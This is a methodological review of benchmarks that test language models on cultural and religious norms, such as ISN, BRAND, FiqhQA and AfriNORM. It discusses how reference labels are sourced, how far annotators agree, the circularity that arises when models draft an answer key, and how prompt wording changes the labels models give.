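ISN and BRAND both have a *scope* column that marks each norm as specific or general, but "specific" means different things in the two datasets. Saffari and colleagues call a norm in ISN specific if its label would change outside Iran. Hossain and colleagues call a norm in BRAND specific if only one religion has it.

The two tests can classify the same item differently. Eating beef is normal in Islam and taboo in Hinduism. Its label changes with the religion, so ISN's test would classify it as specific if applied to religions instead of countries. Under BRAND's test, the Islamic norm is general because Christians eat beef too. Removing one's shoes before entering a mosque gives the opposite result. It is specific under BRAND's test because the custom belongs to Islam, but ISN's test would classify it as general because visitors of any faith are expected to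 do it, so the label stays the same.

BRAND's prompt for identifying scope adds a further ambiguity. It defines a specific norm as one "practiced in a particular religion" and a general norm as one that can also be observed in other religions. Charity fits both definitions, because Muslims practise it and so do followers of other religions. When models are tested on recognising general norms, calling charity specific is therefore consistent with a literal reading of the prompt. The dataset's own description avoids this problem by calling specific norms unique to one religion.

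### Naming the school of law

A more precise design names the tradition in every question. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) does this for Islamic rulings with a benchmark called FiqhQA. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Maliki, Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and a ruling can be correct in one and incorrect in another. The team took 120 questions on worship and related duties from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait and included each school's answer in English and Arabic, making 960 question-and-answer pairs.

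One question is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. The Prophet once did this for Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Maliki and Hanafi schools consider this a privilege of the Prophet's and do not prescribe the prayer for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it, because they see no evidence that the privilege was his alone. If a benchmark's questions specified only "Islam" and not a school, any single answer would contradict two of the four schools.

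Atif and colleagues tested six models. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for the three strongest, including Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English.

| Model and language | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
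| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

GPT-4o averaged 46% in English, but it scored 19 percentage points higher on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. Gemini also had a gap, of 16 points in English and 14 in Arabic by Atif and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it shows no such disparity. They suspect the disparity arises because there is more Hanafi material online. Another possible cause is that the Hanafi answer key was more accurate, because the team knew that school best and corrected several of its entries.

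All six models did worse in Arabic, although the source was in Arabic. The ranking of the models is less trustworthy, because GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also generated the question-and-answer pairs, translated them and judged the responses. People checked the pairs, the translations and a sample of the judgments.

Atif and colleagues also tested abstention, meaning whether a model says "I don't know" instead of answering. They used 12 questions per school, or 48 in each language, and told the models to abstain if they had the slightest doubt. In Arabic, Gemini abstained on 90% of the questions, answered 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. In English, GPT-4o never abstained, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. With stronger warnings, GPT-4o abstained on 38% of the Arabic questions but still got 30% wrong, while Fanar abstained on 84% in Arabic and 4% in English.

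BRAND's one-word prompt has no option for a conditional answer. If a model replied "it depends on the school", Hossain and colleagues might have excluded the reply as irrelevant, so the results could omit the best answer to an item with no settled reference group.

Naming a school still leaves some ambiguity, because scholars disagree within schools and the schools use some terms differently. *Wajib* has its own technical sense in Hanafi law but means the same as *fard*, "obligatory", in the others, which complicates recording the five rulings. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) criticises FiqhQA for leaving out the Shi'i schools, which most Iranians follow, and itself draws on 38 texts from seven schools. It also warns that datasets built from a single source of religious opinions could create a "legal monoculture".

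### Naming a people and a situation

When a norm has no written code, a benchmark can identify whose norm it is by naming a people and describing a scene. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) does this with 65 multiple-choice questions about the Yorùbá, a people of West Africa. In one, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters and does not greet him first. The question asks for Ade's obligation, and the correct answer is that he must greet the elder immediately, because a junior always greets a senior first. The item specifies the people, the roles and the situation, and the word "obligation" makes it clear that the question is about what Ade must do rather than what young people usually do.

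One of the two wrong options in each question tests whether the model ignores the reference group. To write it, Gali and colleagues removed the cultural details from the question and asked a mainstream language model for a general answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose this option on 6 of 65 questions (9.23%) in each language, English and Yorùbá. GPT-5 chose it once in Yorùbá and never in English. Models made more mistakes in Yorùbá mainly because they chose the other wrong option, an invented custom that sounds local. Llama did so on 25 questions (38.46%).

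With only 65 questions, these figures are imprecise, but they separate answers that describe no particular group from answers that describe the right group but get its custom wrong. BRAND's scores combine these two faults. The Yorùbá include Muslims, Christians and followers of traditional religion, so a question about which foods a Yorùbá person may eat could still need a narrower reference group.

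## Where the reference labels come from and how far people agree on them

After establishing whose norm an item describes, researchers must decide which label counts as correct. NormBank, ISN and BRAND each did this differently.

| | NormBank | ISN | BRAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the norms | GPT-3 listed behaviours and people added the circumstances | Claude | ChatGPT and DeepSeek (about 70%), religious books and scholarly sources (about 30%) |
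| Source of the labels | US crowd workers | three Iranian students, by majority vote | not stated |
| Draft label in view | no, the task supplied each label in turn | no | yes, during review |
| Published measure of quality | outside raters judged 55% correct | Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 | none |

### NormBank: the label first, then the circumstances

Ziems and colleagues had crowd workers start from each label in turn and supply circumstances to fit it, whereas annotators usually see an item and choose its label. For example, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay when the smoker is an adult, the other passengers are neither children nor bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules allow it.

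This method produces contrasting versions of the same behaviour, as intended. The proportions of the labels in NormBank don't measure how common each label is in real life, because the task required all three every time.

The workers had to answer five of six test questions correctly and then complete a trial round. Each of the 2,502 submissions in that round received 75 to 200 words of feedback. Ziems and colleagues later audited three random samples of 250 annotations. Workers earned a median of $30 an hour, with a bonus for every condition they added. The bonus encouraged detail, but it may also have led workers to add conditions that a norm didn't need.

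Ziems and colleagues report no agreement figure because the task was creative and subjective. Two workers could invent different circumstances for the same label without contradicting each other. Instead, outside raters judged the finished entries. They found 82.5% of the situations sensible, meaning that all the conditions could be true at once. By majority vote, they judged only 55% correct, meaning that the conditions led to the stated label. On the same test, they judged 61.1% of the situations written by a version of GPT-3 correct.

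The 6-point gap does not show that GPT-3 wrote better norms than people did. If the raters judged 300 situations from each source, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points (recalculated as the square root of 0.55 × 0.45/300 + 0.611 × 0.389/300), so the gap could easily be due to chance. The workers also had the harder job, because Ziems and colleagues wanted unusual situations, while GPT-3 tended to supply typical ones, which raters can recognise more easily.

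Even so, 55% agreement is low for an answer key. RoBERTa matched NormBank's labels on 75.4% of test items, more often than other people agreed with the workers, though the two figures come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable. A model trained on about 125,000 of these norms will have learned the workers' habits along with the norms, and its accuracy reflects both.

### ISN: from reviewing drafts to labelling afresh

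ISN used two methods in succession. The 2024 version, *PSN*, compared 100 samples of output from ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Claude, and chose Claude as the most attuned to Iranian culture. The prompt asked for 20 norms at a time in Farsi, each with a setting, a context and a label. It included three worked examples and a list of places ranging from mosques to the metro. Two native speakers then reviewed each norm and its label and gave their own assessments, and a third settled any conflict.

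For ISN, Saffari and colleagues discarded Claude's labels. Three native speakers labelled each norm independently, and the majority label became the reference. Comparing the old and new labels norm by norm would help measure how much Claude's drafts had influenced the earlier annotators.

### BRAND: review by two specialists

Hossain and colleagues describe how they checked the dataset in more detail than how they labelled it. They recruited two reviewers with M.A. degrees in Religion and Culture through a public Facebook post. The role was paid, but both declined the money after learning that the project was academic. The reviewers came from different religious backgrounds and independently checked every entry's norm, label, scope and religion in both languages. Hossain and colleagues then corrected the errors the reviewers had pointed out, clarified confusing items and removed misleading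 ones. Both reviewers then signed statements confirming the dataset's accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues don't say whether ChatGPT, DeepSeek, a team member or some mixture of these first assigned each label. They also don't report how many labels the reviewers questioned, how often the two reviewers raised the same objection, or what happened when only one of them objected.

The published label shares also differ slightly between the text and a table. The text gives 62.6% expected, 21.9% normal and 15.5% taboo, while the table gives 61%, 24.1% and 14.9%. The counts for each religion add up to 582 normal items out of 2,417, or 24.1%, which matches the table. The difference for "normal" is 2.2 percentage points, or about 53 items, and may come from an earlier round of labelling or a simple mistake.

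### Is a reviewed label as good as an independent one?

A label that a specialist has read and approved is arguably as good as one the specialist wrote, but only if the draft did not sway the specialist, the specialist knew the norm well enough to spot a mistake, and the draft contained the right norms to begin with.

Experiments since 2024 give good reason to think that the draft influences reviewers. *The LLM Effect* (2024) compared expert annotators who assigned topics to transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. On average, their annotations matched the model's 43.9% of the time without suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them. This shows that the label an expert approves is often not the one an expert would have chosen alone. The experts' work didn't necessarily get worse, since a good suggestion can remind someone of a topic they had missed.

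*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger, pre-registered experiment on subjective tasks, with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a model made the workers more confident but not faster, and moved the distribution of their labels towards the model's own.

Neither experiment involved religious norms, and the effect probably varies by item. A specialist who sees eating beef marked "normal" for Hinduism will surely object. The risk is greater at the border between "expected" and "normal". If a draft labels visiting a shrine "expected", a reviewer may find both that label and "normal" defensible. Because reviewers check whether a label is acceptable rather than choosing the best one, they will keep whichever acceptable label the draft used.

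Another difficulty is that the two reviewers came from two religious backgrounds, so at least two of BRAND's four religions had no reviewer who belonged to them. The reviewers' degrees will have helped with scripture and doctrine, but perhaps less with what Buddhists in Bangladesh disapprove of. Each reviewer also had to check four features for each of 2,417 entries, or 9,668 judgments before counting the second language.

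Guessing is also easier to detect when two people label independently than when a reviewer checks a draft label. If one of two independent labellers is guessing, their labels often differ. A reviewer who doesn't know a norm will find it easiest not to object, which leaves the draft label in place. Readers therefore can't tell from the signed statements which labels the reviewers knew to be right and which they had no reason to doubt.

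A reviewer also can't correct a norm that isn't on the list. Hossain and colleagues generated norms with prompts such as one that asked for details about Islam and ended "Explain what to do and what not to do". A prompt like this invites duties and prohibitions and leaves out the many acts that a religion simply permits. Of the 454 items specific to Islam, 53 (12%) are "normal", compared with 154 of the 400 (39%) specific to Christianity. Islamic law has a large category of permitted acts, so the difference probably comes more from how the team collected the norms than from the two religions. Checking each entry would not reveal the imbalance, because every entry could be correct.

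A minority of BRAND's norms come from books and scholarly sources, which reduces this problem. NormBank's workers had more freedom because they could type in conditions that were missing from the menus, and they did so for about 31% of the values they used. The behaviours still came from GPT-3. Saffari and colleagues acknowledge that people might have chosen different norms from the ones Claude proposed, and they plan to try collecting norms without language models.

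### The case for drafting and reviewing

The main strength of BRAND's method is coverage. A small team that writes norms from memory will tend to list the festivals and prohibitions it knows best. A language model can quickly produce candidate norms for courts, workplaces, funerals and pilgrimages across four religions, and a reviewer can then remove the bad ones. Specialist reviewers should also catch gross errors, such as an invented ruling or a custom assigned to the wrong religion, that a crowd worker might miss even when labelling from scratch.

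A team might use a model to write norms to save money, but having it label them too saves little, because a reviewer has to read each norm anyway and choosing one of three labels takes little longer than approving one. If two people labelled all 2,417 items at an assumed 20 seconds per label, the 4,834 labels would take about 27 hours and cost roughly $800 at NormBank's median rate of pay. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also found that a model's suggestions saved annotators no time. The saving matters more for much larger datasets, where statistical methods can correct a model's labels using a smaller set of human ones.

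Hossain and colleagues could have kept the benefits of drafting by hiding the label column from the reviewers and having them label every norm themselves. The team could then have compared the reviewers' labels with each other and with the draft, which would have produced an agreement figure as well as the reference labels.

### Circularity

A test is circular when the answer key was made partly from the answers being tested.

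Suppose a model drafts labels for 100 items and gets 80 right. Reviewers fix 12 of the 20 mistakes and leave the correct labels alone. The final key is then right on 92 items, which might well be better than one person could manage unaided, but all eight remaining mistakes come from the drafting model.

If that model is now tested and gives the same answers as before, it will match the key on its 80 correct labels and its eight uncaught mistakes, for a score of 88%. A second model that also labels 80 items correctly, but makes unrelated mistakes, will score about 74%. It will match about 80% of the key's 92 correct labels, which is 73.6, plus a fraction of a point for the occasional mistake it shares with the key. The two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by about 14 points.

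*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that a model's F1 score on some labels was as much as 0.56 higher when the answer key came from people who had seen its suggestions than when it came from people who had labeled unaided.

Hossain and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by leaving the drafting models, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, out of the test. The five models they tested come from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, so none is from the same family as either drafting model. This matters because models in the same family tend to give similar answers, as *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) found when it compared 11 models' judgments of everyday rules of conduct.

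The exclusion does not correct the eight wrong labels in the invented example, so any model that answers those items correctly still loses points. The exclusion also does not remove mistakes that models from different companies share. The 11 models in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* agreed with one another slightly more than people did, which suggests that the shared element is real but modest. Because of the exclusion, BRAND also provides no evidence about two widely used chatbots.

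People assigned ISN's labels without using Claude's drafts, so a test of Claude on ISN would not reward it for repeating its own labelling mistakes. Claude would still have an advantage because it wrote the questions.

### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs who choose the same label. This share can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of items in a dataset are "expected", two annotators who ignore the items and answer "expected" at random 90% of the time, and otherwise use one other label, will agree on about 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

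*Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. Suppose n annotators label each of N items. For item i, let n<sub>ij</sub> be the number of annotators who chose label j. The share of pairs who agree on that item is

P<sub>i</sub> = (Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub>² − n) / (n(n − 1))

With three annotators, an item's agreement score is 1 when all three choose the same label, since (9 − 3)/6 = 1. A two-to-one split scores (4 + 1 − 3)/6 = 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Three different labels score 0. The observed agreement, P, is the average score over all items.

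Next comes the agreement expected by chance. If p<sub>j</sub> is label j's share of all the labels given, then

P<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>²

and kappa is

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

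Saffari and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 for ISN. To turn that back into a percentage of pairs, one needs the label shares. In *PSN*, 51.5% of norms were "expected", 27.4% "normal" and 21.1% "taboo", which would make chance agreement 0.515² + 0.274² + 0.211² = 0.385. ISN's labels are spread a little more evenly, which lowers chance agreement to about 0.36. Rearranging the formula gives

P = 0.36 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.718

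Two of ISN's annotators chose the same label for roughly 72% of norms. This figure is approximate because it was recalculated from the shares of the final labels rather than of every individual vote, but using *PSN*'s shares would only change it to 73%.

If the three annotators never gave three different labels, the 72% agreement figure can be used to calculate how often they were unanimous. Unanimous items count as 1 and split items as 1/3, so the unanimous share is (0.72 − 1/3)/(2/3), or 58%. One annotator therefore disagreed with the label that became the reference for about two norms in five.

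### A fair ceiling for model scores

Saffari and colleagues report 76% agreement for taboo, 58% for expected and only 38% for normal. These figures appear to be the shares of items on which all three annotators agreed. Weighted by *PSN*'s label shares, they average 56%, close to the 58% calculated above.

On that reading, and again leaving out three-way splits, the unanimous share plus a third of the rest gives the rate at which two annotators matched each other, and the unanimous share plus two thirds of the rest gives the rate at which an annotator matched the final label.

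| Reference label | All three agreed | Two annotators matched each other | An annotator matched the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Expected | 58% | 72% | 86% |
| Normal | 38% | 59% | 79% |

The last two columns are recalculations. The percentages in the first column could instead be separate kappas for each label, which would also fit the overall kappa. The middle column would then change by up to about eight points, but the order of the labels would stay the same.

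A fourth Iranian student who took the test would probably score somewhere between the two right-hand columns. The last column overestimates that score because each annotator's own vote helped decide the final label. The middle column underestimates it because a majority vote of three varies less than a single annotator's label. On "normal" items, the student might therefore score between 59% and 79%, and a model in that range would be doing about as well as a person from the same background.

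This is a standard of comparison rather than a strict upper limit, because a model that knew which label most Iranians would choose could beat a typical individual, who sometimes holds a minority view. But once a model scores well above the range for people, further gains are more likely to come from matching these three annotators than from knowing more about Iran. Several models scored near zero on "normal" items, which disagreement among people cannot explain.

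No such range exists for BRAND, because nobody has published how often two people would give its items the same label. Agreement may well be higher than ISN's for items that come straight from scripture, and lower for customs. A random sample would be enough to estimate it. If two knowledgeable people labelled 200 items without seeing the existing labels, and agreed on about 72% of them, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way.

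### High agreement on an easier question

*The “Knowledge–Behavior Gap” in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for CulShield, a benchmark of 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. This is much higher than ISN's 0.56, but how informative an agreement figure is depends on the question the annotators had to answer.

However, the two sets of annotators had different tasks. CulShield's team used GPT-4o to extract statements about taboos from websites, many of them travel guides and blogs, and then used software to group similar statements. The team kept a group if it contained at least two statements or one from an authoritative source, such as a government publication, and chose one statement to represent it. Three domain experts verified these already filtered taboos and did not have to distinguish "expected" from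 "normal". ISN's annotators also agreed most often on taboos.

The filter would pass a mistaken claim if two blogs repeated it. CulShield also allows more circularity than BRAND does. GPT-4o extracted the taboos, wrote questions about them and judged the models' answers to the open-ended ones, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of it, was among the models tested. He and colleagues checked the judging against human annotators and found good agreement, with a two-rater kappa of 0.85. That supports the judgments, but GPT-4o-mini may still benefit from familiar sources and phrasing.

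### What a majority vote leaves out

ISN's final labels don't distinguish a unanimous vote from a two-to-one vote. A good argument for this is that a norm belongs to a group, so the majority's answer is arguably the norm and the minority's answers are exceptions to it. A single correct label also makes accuracy easy to calculate.

Three votes are a small sample for finding a majority, though. Suppose 60% of Iranians consider an act taboo and 40% consider it normal. Three people chosen at random will vote "taboo" by majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. About 35% of the time, the benchmark will record the minority view as the norm. Keeping the vote counts would at least show users when a vote was close, but it wouldn't correct the label.

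Majority labels depend on who the annotators are as well as how many there are. ISN's annotators were two men and one woman, all Iranian university students living abroad. Whenever the two men agreed, the woman's vote could not affect the label, even on norms about women. Saffari and colleagues noticed a difference in agreement between the male and female annotators and suggest that gender affects how people interpret norms about family roles and public behaviour. They acknowledge that majority voting may have suppressed individual opinions, and plan to recruit annotators of different ages, regions and educational backgrounds.

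Larger groups of annotators can disagree widely. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* used 400 rules of thumb from an earlier American dataset, each rated by 50 people from a pool of 100. The raters estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing from five bands that ran from under 1% to over 90%. Their agreement was −0.032 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level, as it is for kappa. Agreement among the 11 language models was between 0.109 and 0.155, depending on the prompt.

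Alpha can be near zero even when people hold fairly similar views. If nearly everyone picks one of the top two bands for nearly every rule, the answers vary little between rules, and the correction for chance cancels most of the apparent agreement. But a low alpha still makes it harder to justify reducing the 50 answers to one. The paper does this by taking the most common answer for each rule, and concedes that this overlooks variation between people. Most of the 292,000 rules in the original dataset have a label from only one person, so their labels can't show how much people differ.

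The best way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If one annotator has misread an item, a majority vote is the right remedy. If the definitions overlap, as they do for "expected" and "normal", the definitions need to be fixed, because more votes will only measure the confusion. If the annotators are thinking of different sects or regions, each may be right about a different reference group. For example, if Hindus from northern India and West Bengal disagree about eating meat, the benchmark needs a separate item for each region.

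Voting is also the wrong way to settle a label that reports what a text says. If two reviewers misremember a rule and a third can cite the passage, the third is right. BRAND's "canonical or mainstream" labels combine both kinds of question, so choosing how to settle disagreements would have required separating them first.

Releasing each annotator's label alongside the final one would let users make these distinctions. Users could report scores on unanimous and split items separately, or give partial credit. On an item with two votes for "taboo" and one for "normal", a model that answered "normal" would get a third of a point instead of none.

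The AllFaith benchmark, from *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models mention religion when people ask about matters such as grief, marriage or honesty. It uses human expectations as its baseline instead of correct answers. In a survey, 1,125 Americans each rated 10 questions from a pool of 343, using a scale from 1 to 5 to say whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Most questions received 32 or 33 ratings, and their average became the human baseline.

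This gives a much broader sample of opinion than ISN's three students, but Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the greatest mismatch between human expectations and the models' behaviour. A large gap on those questions is therefore partly a result of the selection, and would be smaller on the full set. The team also used one of the 27 tested models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to judge all the answers, though it only had to check for any mention of religion, which left little room for favouritism.

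Averaging loses information, as voting does. People's ratings averaged about 3, or "maybe", across the question categories. An average of 3 could mean that nearly everybody answered "maybe", or that half answered "definitely yes" and half "definitely not", and a chatbot would need to handle the two cases differently. Wingate and colleagues found that more religious participants expected more references to religion, so some of the middling averages combine groups with different expectations.

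## How prompt wording changes the labels

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's labels change when someone rewords the instruction but means to ask the same question. Every benchmark uses one of many possible wordings, so its scores depend partly on that choice. ISN has the most direct evidence for the labels "expected", "normal" and "taboo", because it tested six models on the same Iranian norms with two prompt templates.

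### Two templates for the same norms

Saffari and colleagues ran their tests in October 2024. Their structured template gives the instruction and definitions first, then lists the environment, any demographic features and the norm. The free-form template puts the environment and the norm in a question. Both templates use the same label names, label order and definitions.

The scores below are weighted F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, with more common labels given more weight. The norms are in English and the prompt does not mention Iran.

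| Model | Structured | Free-form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.577 | 0.462 | −0.115 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.564 | 0.398 | −0.166 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.502 | 0.435 | −0.067 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.434 | −0.057 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.481 | 0.345 | −0.136 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 |

Aya's English scores are identical to three decimal places for every label, with and without a mention of Iran. This suggests that someone copied one set of results into both tables, so Aya's zero drop is not a sign of robustness. The other five models lost 0.108 on average (recalculated from the table), more than the 0.096 gap between the best and worst of them on the structured template. Mixtral also fell from second to fourth among the five.

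The free-form prompts may also have omitted demographic features. The printed template has no blank for them, although the paper describes it as including them. If the tests left them out, a norm for women was presented as a norm for everyone. Only 522 of the 1,699 norms (31%) have such features, so the omission is unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores. For it to account for all of Mixtral's loss, the F1 score on those norms would have to fall by roughly 0.166/0.307 = 0.54, almost to zero. This is a rough check because F1 is not a simple average over items.

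The free-form question is also awkward because it describes an environment "where the norm is" the behaviour being labelled. For example, one of ISN's taboo items is going without a hijab in the street, but the template describes a street where going without a hijab is the norm. A model that accepts this premise will answer "expected".

Llama 3's scores fit this explanation. Its F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.245 for "taboo" and was 0.008 for "normal", but it fell only from 0.698 to 0.631 for "expected". A model that labelled every item "expected" would have a recall of 1 for that label and a precision of 0.449, the share of ISN's items with that label. Its F1 for "expected" would be 2 × 0.449/1.449 = 0.62, close to Llama 3's 0.631.

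### Naming Iran and giving the norms in Farsi

Adding "in Iran" to the prompt specifies whose norms apply. In English, it raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 from 0.577 to 0.609 and Mixtral's from 0.564 to 0.611. The gains came mainly from "taboo", where all six models improved and GPT-4o rose from 0.715 to 0.810. On "normal", five of the six got worse. Naming the country evidently helps a model recognise prohibitions, but not separate what people permit from what they encourage. Even with "in Iran" in the prompt, GPT-4o labelled travelling abroad without a spouse's permission "expected", although ISN labels it taboo for women.

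Saffari and colleagues also gave the models the norms in Farsi while keeping the instructions in English. Here, naming Iran made little difference to most models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.570 to 0.581, and four other models' scores changed by less than 0.01. Aya's score rose much more, from 0.385 to 0.532, mostly because it did better on "expected".

The effect is probably small because norms written in Farsi already suggest Iran. GPT-4o's F1 for "taboo" was 0.801 on Farsi norms with no mention of the country, nearly the same as its 0.810 on English norms with Iran named. But Farsi also lowered its F1 for "normal" from 0.219 to 0.109, which cancelled the gain. Llama 3.1 did better overall in Farsi than in English and Mixtral did worse, so the language of the norms has no consistent effect. BRAND's comparison of English and Bengali is harder to interpret because the instructions change language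 along with the norms.

The free-form template also lowered 11 of the 12 Farsi scores, once one apparent misprint is corrected. With Iran named, GPT-4o's printed average is 0.581 under both templates. But multiplying each label's share of ISN by the model's free-form score for that label gives a free-form average of 0.449 × 0.750 + 0.311 × 0.080 + 0.240 × 0.785 = 0.550.

How much context a prompt should include depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, because a prompt that states the relevant rule tests reading comprehension more than cultural knowledge. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with different amounts of context, using 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model had to say whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral. The best models scored below 60% when the prompt gave the country and a general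 value such as hygiene. They scored higher, but still below 82%, when it stated the rule itself, for example that one should not eat with the left hand. In a small check, people scored above 90% with the country and value, and above 95% with the rule.

Naming the group is still worthwhile. Kadous and colleagues found that the spread in scores between religious traditions shrank from 0.55 to 0.31 when the prompt stated the user's tradition, and to 0.23 when it also included a guide to that tradition. However, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that naming the group does not guarantee accuracy and that prompts in the local language do not necessarily overcome a model's cultural defaults.

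### Range and flip rate

Researchers can measure prompt sensitivity by comparing total scores or individual labels. The *range* is the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across several wordings. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose label changes from one wording to another, whether or not the change is an improvement.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model labels 100 norms under prompts A and B.

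| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong under A | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% under both prompts, so the range is zero, but 15 norms went from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Suppose that 5 of the 15 norms that were wrong under both prompts also changed label, say from "expected" to "taboo" where the reference label is "normal". The flip rate is then (15 + 15 + 5)/100 = 35%. It could be as high as 60% with the same accuracy if the 30 errors under A and the 30 under B fell on entirely different norms.

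If accuracy falls by 10 points from one template to another, at least 10% of the labels must have changed, so the range in accuracy sets a minimum for the flip rate. Saffari and colleagues published scores but not the label for each item, so ISN's exact flip rate between templates is unknown.

The range is more useful for ranking models, and the flip rate is more useful for checking whether a chatbot will give two believers the same answer to the same question. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes two related measures, sensitivity and consistency. Errica and colleagues, who proposed them, found that they reveal difficult items and classes that accuracy hides.

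A model that samples its answers will change some labels even when the prompt stays the same, so researchers should run one prompt twice and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate between different prompts. If a flip means any change across the wordings tested, the same model will also have a higher flip rate with 12 wordings than with two.

### Why small changes can flip a label

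The prompt-based classification described in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) shows the mechanism. The model gives each label a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

At temperature 0, the model outputs the label with the highest probability, so a small change in wording can change the label when the top two probabilities are close. Suppose the model gives a norm probabilities of 0.41 for "expected", 0.39 for "normal" and 0.20 for "taboo". If a new wording adds 0.1 to the score (logit) for "normal" and leaves the other scores unchanged, the weight of "normal" is multiplied by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. It rises from 0.39 to 0.431, which is more than 0.41, so the answer changes to "normal". If the model had started at 0.90 for "expected" and 0.07 for "normal", the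 score for "normal" would have to rise by more than ln(0.90/0.07), or about 2.6, to change the answer.

Slight rewording is likely to change mainly the labels of borderline norms, so a benchmark with many of them will look more prompt-sensitive than one full of clear cases. A larger change, such as asking a question with a false premise, can also change the labels of clearer norms.

The table separates seven kinds of change.

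| What changes | Likely mechanism | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Template | the grammar may imply an answer or obscure the behaviour to be judged | Iranian norms, etiquette |
| Label order | the model takes account of each word's position | film reviews, offensiveness, politeness |
| Label names | each word has its own everyday meaning | offensiveness, politeness, emotion, irony |
| Definitions | they move the border between two labels | offensiveness, politeness, emotion, irony |
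| One-word answers | the model cannot set out reasons first | everyday moral scenarios |
| Language | the training text differs, and the language hints at a country | Iranian norms |
| Persona | the model imitates what it associates with that kind of person | etiquette |

#### Label order

ISN's prompt lists the options as "normal", "expected", "taboo", whereas BRAND's lists "expected" first. *Soft Contextualized Encoder* explains that this could matter because a language model encodes the position of every word, so its answer is not guaranteed to stay the same when the labels are reordered.

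Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether reversing the numbers on a rating scale changes the labels that ten models give, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with 25 labelled examples in the prompt. The software always picked the most probable token. The team then repeated the test with 1 meaning very positive instead of very negative, and converted the answers back to the original scale to compare them. The share of labels that changed ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick.

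At temperature 0.7, some models changed nearly as many labels when the team repeated a prompt as they did after the reversal. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% of its labels on a repeat and 21% after the reversal, a difference that could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none on a repeat and 10.5% after the reversal. The reversal had a statistically reliable effect beyond run-to-run variation for six of the ten models.

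These rates would not apply exactly to a norm prompt. Renumbering a scale changes what each code means, which is a bigger change than listing "normal" before "expected". The norm labels also form a looser scale than film review ratings, which run from bad to good.

Wang and colleagues varied prompt and model settings on smaller models, and only reducing the number of classes consistently improved both accuracy and stability. This is a better argument for using three labels instead of five than Saffari and colleagues' concern about ambiguity. Adding worked examples carries risks because their position in the prompt can also affect the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its labels in at least one of the alternative positions, and its accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the sentence to be rated.

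#### Names and definitions

Renaming a label can change a model's answers more than moving it in the list. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) varied the instructions for rating offensiveness and politeness and for detecting emotion and irony. For the five open models they tested, new label names and scales generally changed the answers most. Adding definitions had a moderate effect, and replacing ordinary words in the instruction with synonyms usually had a small one.

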